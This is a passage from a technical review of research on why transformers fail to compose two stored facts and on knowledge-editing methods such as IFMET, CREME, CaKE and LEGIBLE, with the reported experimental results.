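The second copies are necessary because the lower layers hold the facts for the first hop, while the upper layers need their own copy of every fact used as a second hop. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours the method that stores less. Stronger weight decay made the change happen earlier, as this explanation predicts.

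The same count explains why the network fails to combine isolated facts. It can reproduce an isolated fact from its lower layers, and no training example requires it to store another copy higher up.

### Which of the two facts has to be familiar

Wang and colleagues tested questions in which both facts were isolated, so they could not tell which one caused the failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* separates the two. The researchers built a world of the same size, with the same split and ratio, and tested all four combinations:

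| First-hop fact | Second-hop fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | over 80% |
| Combined | Isolated | almost zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost zero |

The network can answer a two-hop question whose first fact appeared only on its own in training, but not one whose second fact did. Accuracy rose first on questions whose facts had both appeared in combinations during training, and considerably later on those whose first fact had appeared only on its own.

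The researchers suspected that this order reflects how the network represents the bridge entity. A network could represent Lennon with one hidden state for "the performer of Imagine" and an unrelated one for "the performer of Jealous Guy". A second hop learned with one state would then not work with the other.

They tested this by patching. In a two-hop question, they replaced the layer-5 state for the bridge entity with the state from a single-fact prompt that leads to the same entity from a different source. They also replaced the second relation's token with one from a question that has another answer, so that it could carry no trace of the right answer. If the network still gave the right answer, it treated the two states as the same entity.

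Early in training, inserting the state rarely succeeded. The success rate rose first for states taken from combined facts, along with accuracy on questions made of two combined facts. Later it rose for states taken from isolated facts, along with accuracy on questions with an isolated first hop. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network depended on it. The inserted state came from a prompt about a different source, so a direct link between the original source and the answer cannot explain the successes.

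### Why the upper layers do not learn the fact

Suppose a network is learning the single fact that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. Its lower layers can look this up from the words "Lennon" and "spouse", so by layer 5 the hidden state already represents Ono. The upper layers only have to convert that representation into the output word. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive a representation of Lennon and have to look up his spouse themselves, which training on the single fact never required them to do.

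*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* offers three pieces of evidence for this account. The first is a test of how simple the upper layers' work is. At the relation's token, the researchers looked for a single matrix W that predicts the final hidden state from an earlier one:

h(final) ≈ W · h(ℓ)

For single facts, the prediction was nearly perfect from layer 5 onward. For two-hop questions, it was clearly worse at layer 5 and improved in the layers above, which suggests that those layers were still bringing in the bridge entity. But a good linear fit does not prove that the upper layers retrieve no information.

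Blocking attention gives more direct evidence. When a network answers a single-fact prompt, the relation's token has to read the entity from the token before it. Blocking this in the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 had little effect. In two-hop questions, the researchers blocked the second relation's token from reading the first relation's token, which holds the bridge entity. Doing this in the lower layers hardly changed accuracy, but doing it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

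Finally, the researchers took hidden states that represent entities and relations at layer 5, fed them into layer 6 in pairs, and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answers to the isolated facts. Accuracy rose substantially on both of the combinations that had failed, although training still included no two-hop example with an isolated fact. This is the strongest of the three results, because the extra training taught the upper layers only the facts they were thought to lack.

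A change to the training data can have a similar effect. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept the architecture unchanged and added a copy of each individual fact with a meaningless token in front. The token shifts the entity to the position where the bridge entity arises in a two-hop question, and the relation to the position of the second relation. In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, the network then learned to answer all two-hop questions about isolated facts.

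Three further runs show what this depended on:

- When only the isolated facts appeared in the shifted format, the network failed on them. The combined facts had to appear in it too.
- When only some of the isolated facts appeared in it, accuracy rose only partway.
- When the researchers removed all two-hop examples, the network failed on every two-hop question.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the isolated facts to a method of composing that the network learned from the combined facts. They did not examine the network's internals to test this explanation. In a world as large as the one Wang and colleagues used, generalisation came later and was still incomplete when training ended. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that a standard transformer cannot use an isolated fact as a second hop.

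### Invented people in ordinary sentences

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) uses short English biographies of 100,000 invented people, which are much closer to ordinary text than three-token questions are. Each person has a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work, plus one friend and one enemy among the others.

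Karmim and colleagues divided the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friends and enemies. They trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 on biographies of everyone and, for the first group only, on sentences that combine two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". They then fine-tuned the network on two-hop questions about three-quarters of the first group, and tested it on questions about the remaining quarter and the second group.

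Without any combining sentences, the network recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but answered two-hop questions at chance. The table shows what several kinds of combining text added. The structured records express the same facts as lists of entities, relations and values:

| Combining text in pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, first group | Two-hop accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 0.02 | 0.02 |
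| Sentences that leave the friend out | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Records that leave the friend out | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Sentences and records of both kinds | 0.76 | 0.01 |

None of the nine mixtures helped with the second group. A Llama-style network of the same size gave similar results, with up to 0.78 for the first group. Performance on three-hop questions stayed at chance in every case.

Sentences that name the friend did not help on their own, perhaps because the network could predict "Ashford" from the name Delia Crane just before it and never had to work out who the friend was. Karmim and colleagues similarly suggest that such sentences encourage direct associations.

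The score of 0.76 probably overstates how often the network composed facts. The test questions were new at fine-tuning, but the pretraining text may already have stated where Marcus Halloway's friend was born. Two other results from the same network also suggest memorised answers. It named a person's friend or enemy correctly only 60% of the time, less often than it correctly answered two-hop questions that depend on those facts. When it knew both single facts behind a two-hop question, it answered correctly only 60% of the time, which is below its average for all two-hop questions.

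This comparison warrants some caution. The network may identify a friend internally well enough to find her birth city, yet fail to write her full name. The breakdown also conflicts with the 99% accuracy on single facts that the researchers report for the same network. They conclude that the combining text taught the network associations about particular people, not a reusable way of composing facts. The failure on the second group is better supported because it occurred with every mixture.

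### Storing each fact twice

If composing requires one copy of a fact in the lower layers and another in the upper ones, it should also take up more of a network's capacity. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, looked for this cost. Earlier work on plain facts had found that transformers can store about 2 bits of information per parameter. The number of facts that fit into a network is then roughly

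F = 2N ÷ (k · b)

where N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits per fact and k the number of copies. As an illustration with invented numbers, a network with 1 million parameters could hold 100,000 facts of 20 bits each if it stored them once, but only 50,000 if it stored them twice.

The researchers trained networks of different sizes on two-hop questions and compared each network's learning capacity with the 2-bit figure. The results were consistent with a network storing each fact twice when it had to answer immediately, and once when it could write out the bridge entity first. Some very small networks got stuck memorising each two-hop answer separately, although composing the facts would have worked better.

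The researchers claim only "some support" for their hypothesis. The method measures how much a network stores, but not where, so a network that stored each fact once but wasted half its capacity in some other way would produce the same total. The result is valuable because it agrees with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found and comes from a completely different kind of measurement.

### The identity bridge

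In all the successful experiments so far, the networks were trained on some two-hop examples. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) used none. They trained their networks only on single facts and an exercise they call the identity bridge, in which the network receives a bridge entity as input and must output the same entity.

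The exercise addresses the hypothesis that a bridge entity has one form as an output and another as an input. Lin and colleagues first checked whether the two forms differ. They took the hidden state that a network produces for "the performer of Imagine" and inserted it in place of "John Lennon" in a prompt about his spouse. A network trained only on single facts never gave the right answer, so the state that leads to the output "Lennon" did not work as the input "Lennon". The two-hop curse experiments on large models lacked this kind of direct test.

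With the identity bridge, the networks answered two-hop questions almost perfectly in the simplest world, which had one first relation and one second relation. When the researchers included the bridge for only some bridge entities, accuracy closely followed the share of entities included.

But the networks had probably not learned to take two steps. Lin and colleagues found that a one-layer model could do the task as well, and this model merely adds up the scores that each token in the question gives to each possible answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Imagine" gives 4 points to Lennon and 2 to Ono, "performer" gives 3 points to every performer, and "spouse" gives 6 to every spouse. For the two-hop question, the totals are

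Lennon = 4 + 3 + 0 = 7

Ono = 2 + 0 + 6 = 8

A single addition is enough for Ono to win. Her 2 points from "Imagine" put her ahead, since every other spouse has only 6. No training example links the song to her, but Lin and colleagues trace those points to the identity bridge. The bridge requires "Lennon" to give a high score to Lennon, and the fact about his spouse requires it to give one to Ono as well. "Imagine" must also give a high score to Lennon. Gradient descent tends to find weights that contain few separate patterns, so it reuses Lennon's pattern for "Imagine", which gives Ono points too. The researchers prove this for the one-layer model in the simplest world.

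The evidence for a full-sized GPT-2 is indirect. Its scores showed similar patterns, and its accuracy fell along with the one-layer model's as the number of first relations rose from one to nine. Venuto and Venuto tried the identity bridge without two-hop examples in their own world, where 20 relations can occur at either hop, and accuracy was zero.

The result weakens the inference, used in many of the earlier tests, that a correct answer is evidence of composition if the source and the answer never appeared together in training. In the identity-bridge experiments, the network formed a direct link from the source to the answer even though the two never appeared together. For the invented residents of Tokyo that Feng and colleagues taught to OLMo, the frozen-layer tests give some evidence against such a link. A direct link from John Doe to Japanese should have worked even when only the last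 eight layers could learn, but the model failed the two-hop questions in that setting.

### Using the same layers twice

If isolated facts fail only because the upper layers lack a copy of them, a network that runs through the same layers twice should not have the problem. In a looped transformer, a block of layers f processes the prompt and then processes its own output:

h1 = f(h0), h2 = f(h1)

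A looped transformer reuses the same block, so any fact the block can recall in the first pass is also available in the second. The model trains with this second pass from the start, whereas back-patching gives a model a similar opportunity to recall the fact only after training.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four raised accuracy from almost zero to 97% on questions with an isolated second hop, and to 84% on those with two isolated facts. (A comparison elsewhere in the study puts the latter figure at about 60%.) On natural-language questions made from Wikidata, this looped network reached 79% and 66%.

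Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, had much less success with an ordinary looped transformer. They built two worlds of 500 entities each that shared only their 50 relations. The network learned the single facts of both worlds but was trained on two-hop examples from the first world only. It correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first world and 8.3% of new questions about the second.

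Zhang and Chen used the same two worlds but wrote the facts as short sentences with words such as "is". Their looped transformer never exceeded 1.2% on the second world. The studies differ in how much practice the network had with the entities in question:

| Looped transformer | Two-hop examples per combined fact | Held-back entities served as bridges in training | Best accuracy with two isolated facts |
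|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* | 7.2 | Nearly all, through other facts | 84% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 | None | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen | 2 | None | 1.2% |

In the first experiment, the researchers held back 5% of the facts at random. An entity with one of these facts still had many others, so it almost certainly served as a bridge in some two-hop example. In the other two experiments, no entity from the second world ever served as a bridge. The number of two-hop examples per fact may also matter. Zhang and Chen note that two earlier looped networks, including one by Wang and colleagues, succeeded with about 6.8 and 12.6. Their own network still failed when they doubled the number from two to four.

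### A bridge entity in the wrong format

Fu and colleagues examined their looped network's hidden states to find out what went wrong in the second world. After the first pass, the hidden state at the first relation gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both worlds. The first hop was therefore complete, and the second pass had access to every fact, so the remaining explanation was the form in which the second pass received the bridge entity. The hidden state pointed in a rather different direction from the vector that represents the entity as an input word. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second, where 1 would mean the same direction.

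They corrected this in the finished network, without further training. Between the two passes, they mixed the hidden state h with the input vector e of the most likely bridge entity:

h′ = (1 − α) · h + α · e

Accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1, and approached 100% with α around 0.5. This is a much more convincing repair than back-patching, because one setting at one position worked for nearly every question. It uses the network's top prediction for the bridge entity, but that prediction was already correct.

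The DiscoLoop architecture makes the correction part of the network. After the first pass, it converts every hidden state into probabilities for the next word, averages the input vectors of all words weighted by those probabilities, and adds the result to the state. It was nearly perfect on both worlds of the two-world task. When the facts were written as English sentences, it reached about 95% on the second world, where an ordinary looped transformer had almost no success. Fu and colleagues also trained three looped language models with 440 million parameters on ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 across seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for an ordinary loop, but those benchmarks do not isolate two-hop questions.

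DiscoLoop scored at most 1.2% on the second world in Zhang and Chen's version of the task. They attribute this to the last position, where the second pass receives the answer the network predicted in the first pass and can copy it. Copying is enough for a single fact, so training on single facts stops improving the lookup that two-hop questions need in the second pass. When they removed the added vector at that position only, DiscoLoop reached 97% and 100% in two runs on the original three-token questions.

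From such failures they derived three conditions for success with unfamiliar bridge entities:

- Both hops use the computation with which the network answers single-fact questions.
- The bridge entity enters the second hop as an ordinary word vector.
- The last position cannot read a decoded copy of its own first guess.

Zhang and Chen designed their Baton networks, which are looped transformers, to meet these conditions, and used them to test the second condition alone. They took a version that answered 99% of questions about the second world correctly and made it pass the hidden state itself to the second round instead of the word vector, scaled to the same length. Accuracy fell to 3% or less, as they had predicted, even though the first round still identified the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions. In these networks, then, a bridge entity can be correct and available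 early enough, where all the needed facts are stored, but still be unusable because of its format.

### Training on every word

Most of these small networks learn to predict only the answer. A language model learns to predict every word, which can hinder composition. Once it has worked out the performer in "the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'", training rewards it for predicting the next word, not for representing Lennon.

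Zhang and Chen trained the same Baton networks either on answers only or on every word. One version stores the bridge entity at a position that also has to predict the next word. It answered nearly all questions about the second world when trained on answers only, and none when trained on every word. When they removed the prediction target only at that position in two-hop sentences, accuracy peaked at an average of 93%.

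Another version computes the bridge entity in a separate stream that has no target of its own. When trained on every word, it learned to answer questions about the second world but did not keep the ability. Over six runs, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and ended at 49%, with final values between 14% and 86%. Training only on the answers gave a stable 99%.

During the decline, the network still recalled every individual fact about the second world, and in nearly all runs it found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions. Inserting the correct bridge entity by hand raised accuracy by no more than 18 percentage points. The loss was therefore in the second hop. Averaging out the random variation in which word came next in the training sentences raised the final accuracy to 73%, so that variation caused part of the loss. In further runs, the decline disappeared when the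 answer was the network's only target in two-hop sentences. Zhang and Chen do not know how the other targets damage the second hop.

### From small networks to large models

The small networks differ from language models in ways that could matter. In their training, an entity is usually one token, every question has the same form, and each fact is either combined or isolated. In web text, Lennon is the subject of some sentences and the object of others, and many sentences combine two facts about him. The simple format may also explain the clean boundary at layer 5. Yu and colleagues found that even a single hop in Llama 2 7B can use both lower and deeper layers.

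Some results on large models do fit this pattern. In the first two-hop curse experiment, where models scored at chance, each test chain consisted of two isolated facts whose entities had never served as bridges, like those of the second world in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Balesni and colleagues had partial success with an invented first fact and a real second one. That case resembles pairing an isolated first hop with a combined second hop, provided that pretraining included some of the real facts as combined second hops. Yang and colleagues suspected that the same kind of exposure explained the high scores for countries in SOCRATES.

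One result contradicts a strict version of the rule. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, OLMo 7B learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe only as a single fact, yet could use it as a second hop to some extent. The small networks almost never answered correctly when the second fact had been learned in isolation. A pretrained model may already have late layers that look up facts about Tokyo, because Tokyo is a bridge entity in so much of its training text. A new fact could then become available in those layers without a two-hop example of its own. If so, a large model would need two-hop examples involving the entity or the kind of question, but not one for each fact.

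Increasing model size alone does not seem to remove the difficulty, but fully controlled experiments have covered only a narrow range of sizes. When training included no combining text, Karmim and colleagues found about 1% accuracy on two-hop questions about the second group at 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters. They argue that a larger network would fail in the same way, because more parameters cannot replace missing examples. They also concede that long documents, in which related facts appear close together, might serve the same purpose as their combining sentences. If so, large models could learn to compose facts about many well-known entities but remain poor at composing facts about obscure or newly added ones.

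## What the evidence means for editing a chain of facts

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact in a model's weights and leave everything else unchanged. But changing one fact usually changes others that depend on it. If the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya became a citizen of Latvia, her head of state would be the president of Latvia instead of Vladimir Putin. An editor would like to change only her citizenship and have the model infer the rest.

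### Three claims about a path

If a model composes facts in stages, this ought to be possible. But the statement that a model has a path from source to bridge to answer can mean three different things:

- The path exists in one run. The swap of Texas for California supports this for the Dallas prompt.
- The same path serves many questions. The components that find Lipnitskaya's country would then do so whether the prompt asks for its president, its capital or its language.
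- A change to the weights can redirect the path, so that the consequences of a new fact follow without further edits.

Editors need the last of these, and most of the experiments described so far do not test it. A swap changes hidden states during one run but leaves the weights unchanged. Knowing where a model processes a fact may not even show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the success of edits with the results of causal tracing, a form of activation patching. After accounting for the choice of layer, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success.

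### One edit under three arrangements

Suppose an editor changes Lipnitskaya's citizenship from Russia to Latvia and then asks for the head of state of her country of citizenship. What the editor has to change depends on how the model reaches its answer.

If the model composes facts in stages, it retrieves Russia while processing "the country where Lipnitskaya holds citizenship", and later layers retrieve Russia's head of state. To change her citizenship to Latvia, an edit has to make the model retrieve Latvia instead, early enough and in a form the later layers can use. The fact about Latvia's president needs no change. Training the model to answer "Latvia" when asked for her country may not be enough, because it could learn to produce that word in its last few layers, after retrieval of the head of state has started.

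If the model has memorised a link from Lipnitskaya to Putin, the editor has to weaken that link separately, along with any links from her to Moscow or the rouble.

A model may also store the citizenship fact twice, as the small networks trained from scratch appeared to do. It uses the copy in the lower layers when a prompt names Lipnitskaya and asks about her country. But if the prompt only describes her, as in "The country of citizenship of the 2014 European women's figure skating champion is", she is the bridge entity, and the model has to look up her country in later layers. An editor who changed only the lower copy to Latvia would get the president of Latvia when asking for Lipnitskaya's head of state, but still "Russia" when asking for the champion's country.

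### Ending in the edited fact or passing through it

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether edits have the right consequences by asking multi-hop questions that each depend on at least one edited fact. Liu and colleagues also used these questions to study layer order. A widely used version contains 3,000 invented changes, and another part, MQuAKE-T, uses facts that changed in the real world. On MQuAKE-T, nearly all the editing methods made GPT-J recall the new facts almost perfectly, but its accuracy on multi-hop questions dropped well below that of the unedited model. Chain of thought improved multi-hop accuracy substantially. Making hundreds or thousands of edits at once lowered accuracy further.

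*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark, which has six types of test. One type checks whether an edit carries over to other names for the same subject, and another checks whether it leaves unrelated facts unchanged. Two types use two-hop questions, and models do worst on those, according to *RIPPLECOT* (2024). The best method on RippleEdits stated the new fact in the prompt and did not change the weights.

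Both benchmarks mix two kinds of two-hop question. In some, the edited fact is the second hop, so the new entity is the answer, such as "Latvia" for the skating champion's country. In others, the edited fact is the first hop, so the new entity is the bridge and the answer comes from a fact the model learned before the edit, such as who is president of Latvia.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured the two kinds separately. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters correctly answered 81% to 89% of the questions that ended in that fact, but only 30% of the 213 MQuAKE questions that needed another step after it. In the main test of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, 241 of the 300 two-hop cases ended in an edited fact, so a method can score high overall even if it hardly ever uses a new fact to reach a further conclusion.

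Even the high scores warrant some caution, because a model that outputs "Latvia" too readily will do well on questions whose answer is Latvia. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered only 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly about the same relation for other subjects, such as other people's citizenship.

### Editing shallow and deep layers

Many editors treat an MLP as a key-value memory. They take the vector k that a prompt produces inside the MLP, find an output v* that makes the model give the new answer, and change the weights W as little as possible so that

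W′ · k = v*

Popular methods such as ROME and MEMIT edit early or middle layers, using a prompt that names the subject. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* that such an edit misses the layers where the second hop happens.

The researchers studied the 28-layer model GPT-J. At the last token of two-hop questions, the logit lens showed the bridge entity peaking in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. The researchers then altered the hidden state to lower the bridge entity's logit-lens score. In layers 17 to 19, this reduced the probability of the answer, while lowering an unrelated word's score had no clear effect. A similar test on MLP outputs pointed to layers 17 to 21.

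Next they edited facts with PMET, which changes MLPs in the model's shallow layers. After the edits, GPT-J answered 64% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 3% when it was the second.

The IFMET method edits each fact twice. To change Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, it first edits shallow MLPs using the prompt "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits deeper MLPs using a two-hop prompt that leads to Spain, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".

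Without chain of thought, this raised accuracy on MQuAKE from 11% with PMET to 23%. On questions where the edited fact came late in the chain, accuracy rose from 7% to 33%. Tests on a smaller set of questions show which parts of the method mattered:

| Edit | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|
| PMET only | 15.9% |
| PMET, then the two-hop prompt in shallow layers | 15.1% |
| PMET, then the one-hop prompt in deeper layers | 17.7% |
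| PMET, then the two-hop prompt in deeper layers (IFMET) | 28.4% |

Changing only the depth of the edit or only the prompt made little difference. An edit in deeper layers also seems to need to match the hidden state that arises when the model reaches Spain through another entity. If the model simply held a second copy of the fact in those layers, we might expect a one-hop prompt to be enough to change it there.

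Zhang and colleagues built their two-hop prompts from facts in MQuAKE, so some prompts may closely resemble the test questions. After the two-stage edit, the model also gave the old answer as often as the new one (23% of cases each), so much of the old knowledge was still in use.

### Repairing a failed composition

Editing can also target how a model combines facts it already holds. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CREME, a method for questions where a model has both facts it needs but fails to combine them. For example, Llama 2 7B gave France as the country that C. Auguste Dupin's creator came from. Dupin is a fictional French detective, but his creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American.

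To find out where to intervene, the researchers ran each two-hop question and replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer at a time with its counterpart from the second-hop question, here one about Poe. Attention at the last token in layers 18 and 19 had the largest effect. CREME makes this replacement permanent:

1. Run the two-hop question and record the input k to the attention sublayer's output matrix at the last token.
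2. Run the question about Poe and record the output v of the same matrix at the last token.
3. Change the matrix so that k now produces v, while other inputs produce nearly the same outputs as before.

CREME doesn't need the right answer or a new fact. After it edited Llama 2 7B, the right answer was more probable than the model's original wrong answer in 87.5% of questions, up from 59.5%. On paraphrases, the share rose from 35.7% to 52.9%. This measure is lenient, because the right answer was already more probable in most of the original questions before the edit, even though the model had got them wrong.

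The edit also improved answers to questions other than the one used to make it. When asked in which city Dupin's creator died, the edited model changed its answer from Paris to Baltimore, which is correct. On questions with the same first hop but a different second hop, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 127%. This suggests that the edit strengthened a path that several questions share. However, the inserted output could also encode the answer "American", which might make American cities more likely without the model retrieving Poe.

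### Training a fact into every layer

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) first tested in *CaKE* whether models use the same path for many questions. They replaced the bridge entity at the last token of two-hop questions, for example France with China in a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The answer changed to match the new entity in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5 7B. When they replaced the relation instead, for example "official currency" with "capital", the answer changed as expected only 55% to 56% of the time.

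They also found two patterns in questions that Llama 3 8B failed although it knew both facts. In the first group, the model could use the second fact when the question reached the same bridge entity by another route. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the last token in 60% of these cases, first appearing around layer 10 on average. In the second group, the model never used the second fact in a two-hop question, and Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only 18% of cases, first appearing around layer 21. Back-patching worked better for the first group. Copying the state from the end of the bridge description to the last token usually worked better for the second, which suggests that the information hadn't reached the last token.

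CaKE tries to prevent both problems through training data. It uses LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, in every layer of the model. To teach a model that someone is now a citizen of Japan, it combines plain statements of the fact with two kinds of exercise:

- The prompt gives three people clothes of different colours and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to identify the person before it can use the new fact, so it needs the fact in later layers.
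- The prompt says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks for the page that mentions this person's country. The model has to retrieve Japan and then use it to find the page number.

On MQuAKE, Llama 3 8B reached 57% accuracy with CaKE, compared with 37% for the researchers' own version of IFMET and 16% for ROME. Qwen2.5 7B reached 63% with CaKE, but *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reported only 35% for the same model and method on the same version of MQuAKE. CaKE's advantage may therefore depend heavily on the setup.

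CaKE also did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on questions that pass through an edited fact. Shi measured 27% for CaKE and 30% for fine-tuning in Qwen2.5 7B, and the two were also close in the other models. The page-number exercise requires the model to use Japan as a bridge, but the model might learn to match the word "Japan" with a page in the prompt rather than to look up Japan's head of state in its weights.

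### Editing a whole circuit

Zhao and colleagues developed a method called MCircKE that first maps the components a model uses for a multi-hop question and then trains only those. One of their examples asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country. They run this prompt and a matching one about Lionel Messi, and estimate the importance of each connection between components as

importance = (activation for Santos − activation for Messi) · average gradient

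The gradient measures how much changing that connection would affect the output. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers kept the 4,000 most important connections and applied LoRA to the components those connections joined. The edited model reached 50% accuracy on MQuAKE, compared with 35% for CaKE. In GPT-J the difference was much smaller, at 59% versus 56%.

On 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, they compared the circuit with other choices of what to train:

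| Part of the model trained | New fact on its own | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections, same number | 26% | 15% |
| All MLPs | 59% | 26% |
| Whole model | 61% | 39% |
| Circuit | 73% | 68% |

The comparison with the MLPs supports the idea that an edit has to change more than the place where a fact is stored. Editing random connections is a weaker control, because models edited that way usually failed to learn the fact at all.

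The method builds the circuit from a prompt that chains the facts together, so the editor has to choose a consequence before making the edit. Someone who changes Lipnitskaya's citizenship can't list every question that might depend on it. Zhao and colleagues propose reusing circuits, which could solve this if different questions share them, but they have not tested it. Across 200 circuits in GPT-2 Large, pairs of circuits shared more components than random sets of the same size did. But every circuit may include components that help with almost any factual prompt, so this overlap doesn't show that the questions share a two-hop path.

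They also measured how much each attention head helped the model produce the bridge entity or the final answer. Of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect, 14 mainly helped with the bridge entity, 9 mainly with the answer and 31 with both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the answer heads. This fits a staged order on average, but the 31 shared heads would make it hard to edit one stage without affecting the other.

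Sharing could also spread unwanted changes. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) edited patterns of inference in propositional logic in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The more two patterns' circuits overlapped, the more an edit to one disturbed the other. If facts behave the same way, a path that serves many questions would be easier to reuse, but changing it would be more likely to disturb other answers.

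### Where the second hop uses the bridge entity

Like Balesni and colleagues, Shi attributes the failure of fine-tuned facts to how a model represents the bridge entity. In this account, the second hop works, but fine-tuning trains the model to output "Latvia" without making its internal representation of "the country of citizenship of Lipnitskaya" resemble its representation of Latvia.

To find the layers where the second hop uses the bridge entity, Shi recorded the unedited model's hidden state for an entity in a neutral sentence such as "This is about Latvia". Shi then used it to replace the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the bridge in a two-hop question. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, this worked best in layers 2 to 10, where it raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%. Accuracy was 34% when the prompt named the entity. Replacements in late layers did little, as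 expected under the hypothesis of hopping too late.

A second experiment blocked later tokens from attending to the end of the bridge phrase, starting at a chosen layer. Blocking from layer 22 preserved 86% of the model's correct answers, and blocking from layer 24 preserved 99%. So the second hop needs the bridge entity early but keeps using it until about layer 24.

Shi then compared the hidden state h at the end of the bridge phrase with e, the state that the new entity produces in the neutral sentence:

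distance = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

A distance of 0 would mean that the states are identical. The table gives the median distance at layer 24 in Qwen2.5 7B and the share of questions where the bridge state was closer to the new entity than to the old one:

| Model | Distance from new entity | Closer to new than old entity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.70 | 23% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.79 | about 38% |
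| After CaKE | 0.82 | about 38% |
| After LEGIBLE | 0.16 | 100% |

Fine-tuning and CaKE thus taught the model the new fact without moving the bridge state closer to the new entity.

### Matching the model's own representation

LEGIBLE, the method Shi proposes, adds this distance to the ordinary training loss, L(text). To teach a model that Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, it trains on a sentence stating the fact and six paraphrases. It also takes short descriptions of the bridge entity, such as "Lipnitskaya's country of citizenship", and pulls the hidden state at the end of each towards the state for Latvia. The total loss is

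L = L(text) + w · [L(read) + L(keep)]

where L(read) is the distance and w is the weight of the added terms. L(keep) penalises changes to the same kind of description for three other people, to stop the model from making everyone Latvian. The method applies both added terms at the layer where the second hop stops using the bridge entity, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5 7B. Training includes no two-hop questions.

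On the 213 questions that pass through an edited fact, the models' accuracy was:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CaKE | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Unedited model on its original facts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

AlphaEdit, a method related to ROME, writes the new fact into early MLPs at the subject's name. It did well on these questions without an explicit bridge target, and it moved the bridge state towards the new entity. But when only the second hop was edited, Qwen2.5 7B answered just 9% of questions correctly with AlphaEdit, compared with 82% with LEGIBLE.

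Several comparisons suggest that the choice of target matters. In Qwen2.5 7B, raising w from 0 to 3 increased accuracy from 0.30 to 0.71 and reduced the distance from 0.79 to 0.16. With the same layer and weight, but with the vector that makes the model output the entity's name as the target, accuracy was only 0.22 to 0.23 across the three models. With the vector for the name as an input word, it was 0.25 to 0.27. Both replacement targets are close to those that Balesni and colleagues tried in their auxiliary losses.

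The comparison with the unedited model favours LEGIBLE, which trains a model to give short answers. An unedited model often writes out its reasoning and may not reach the answer within the ten-token limit. Shi reduced this problem in a further test by showing the models four examples of direct answers and having another model judge the results. The unedited Qwen2.5 7B then answered 54% of the original questions with its own facts. It answered 67% after LEGIBLE retrained the first fact of each question without changing it, and 46% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences. LEGIBLE therefore improved the use of known facts, but by less than the gap between 0.54 and 0.71 suggests.

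This improvement did not spread to other facts. After LEGIBLE retrained 120 facts of one relation, accuracy on questions about other facts of the same relation stayed nearly the same, at 0.56 compared with 0.54. LEGIBLE seems to repair individual bridge entities without teaching the model a general way to compose facts.

### Replacing only the bridge entity

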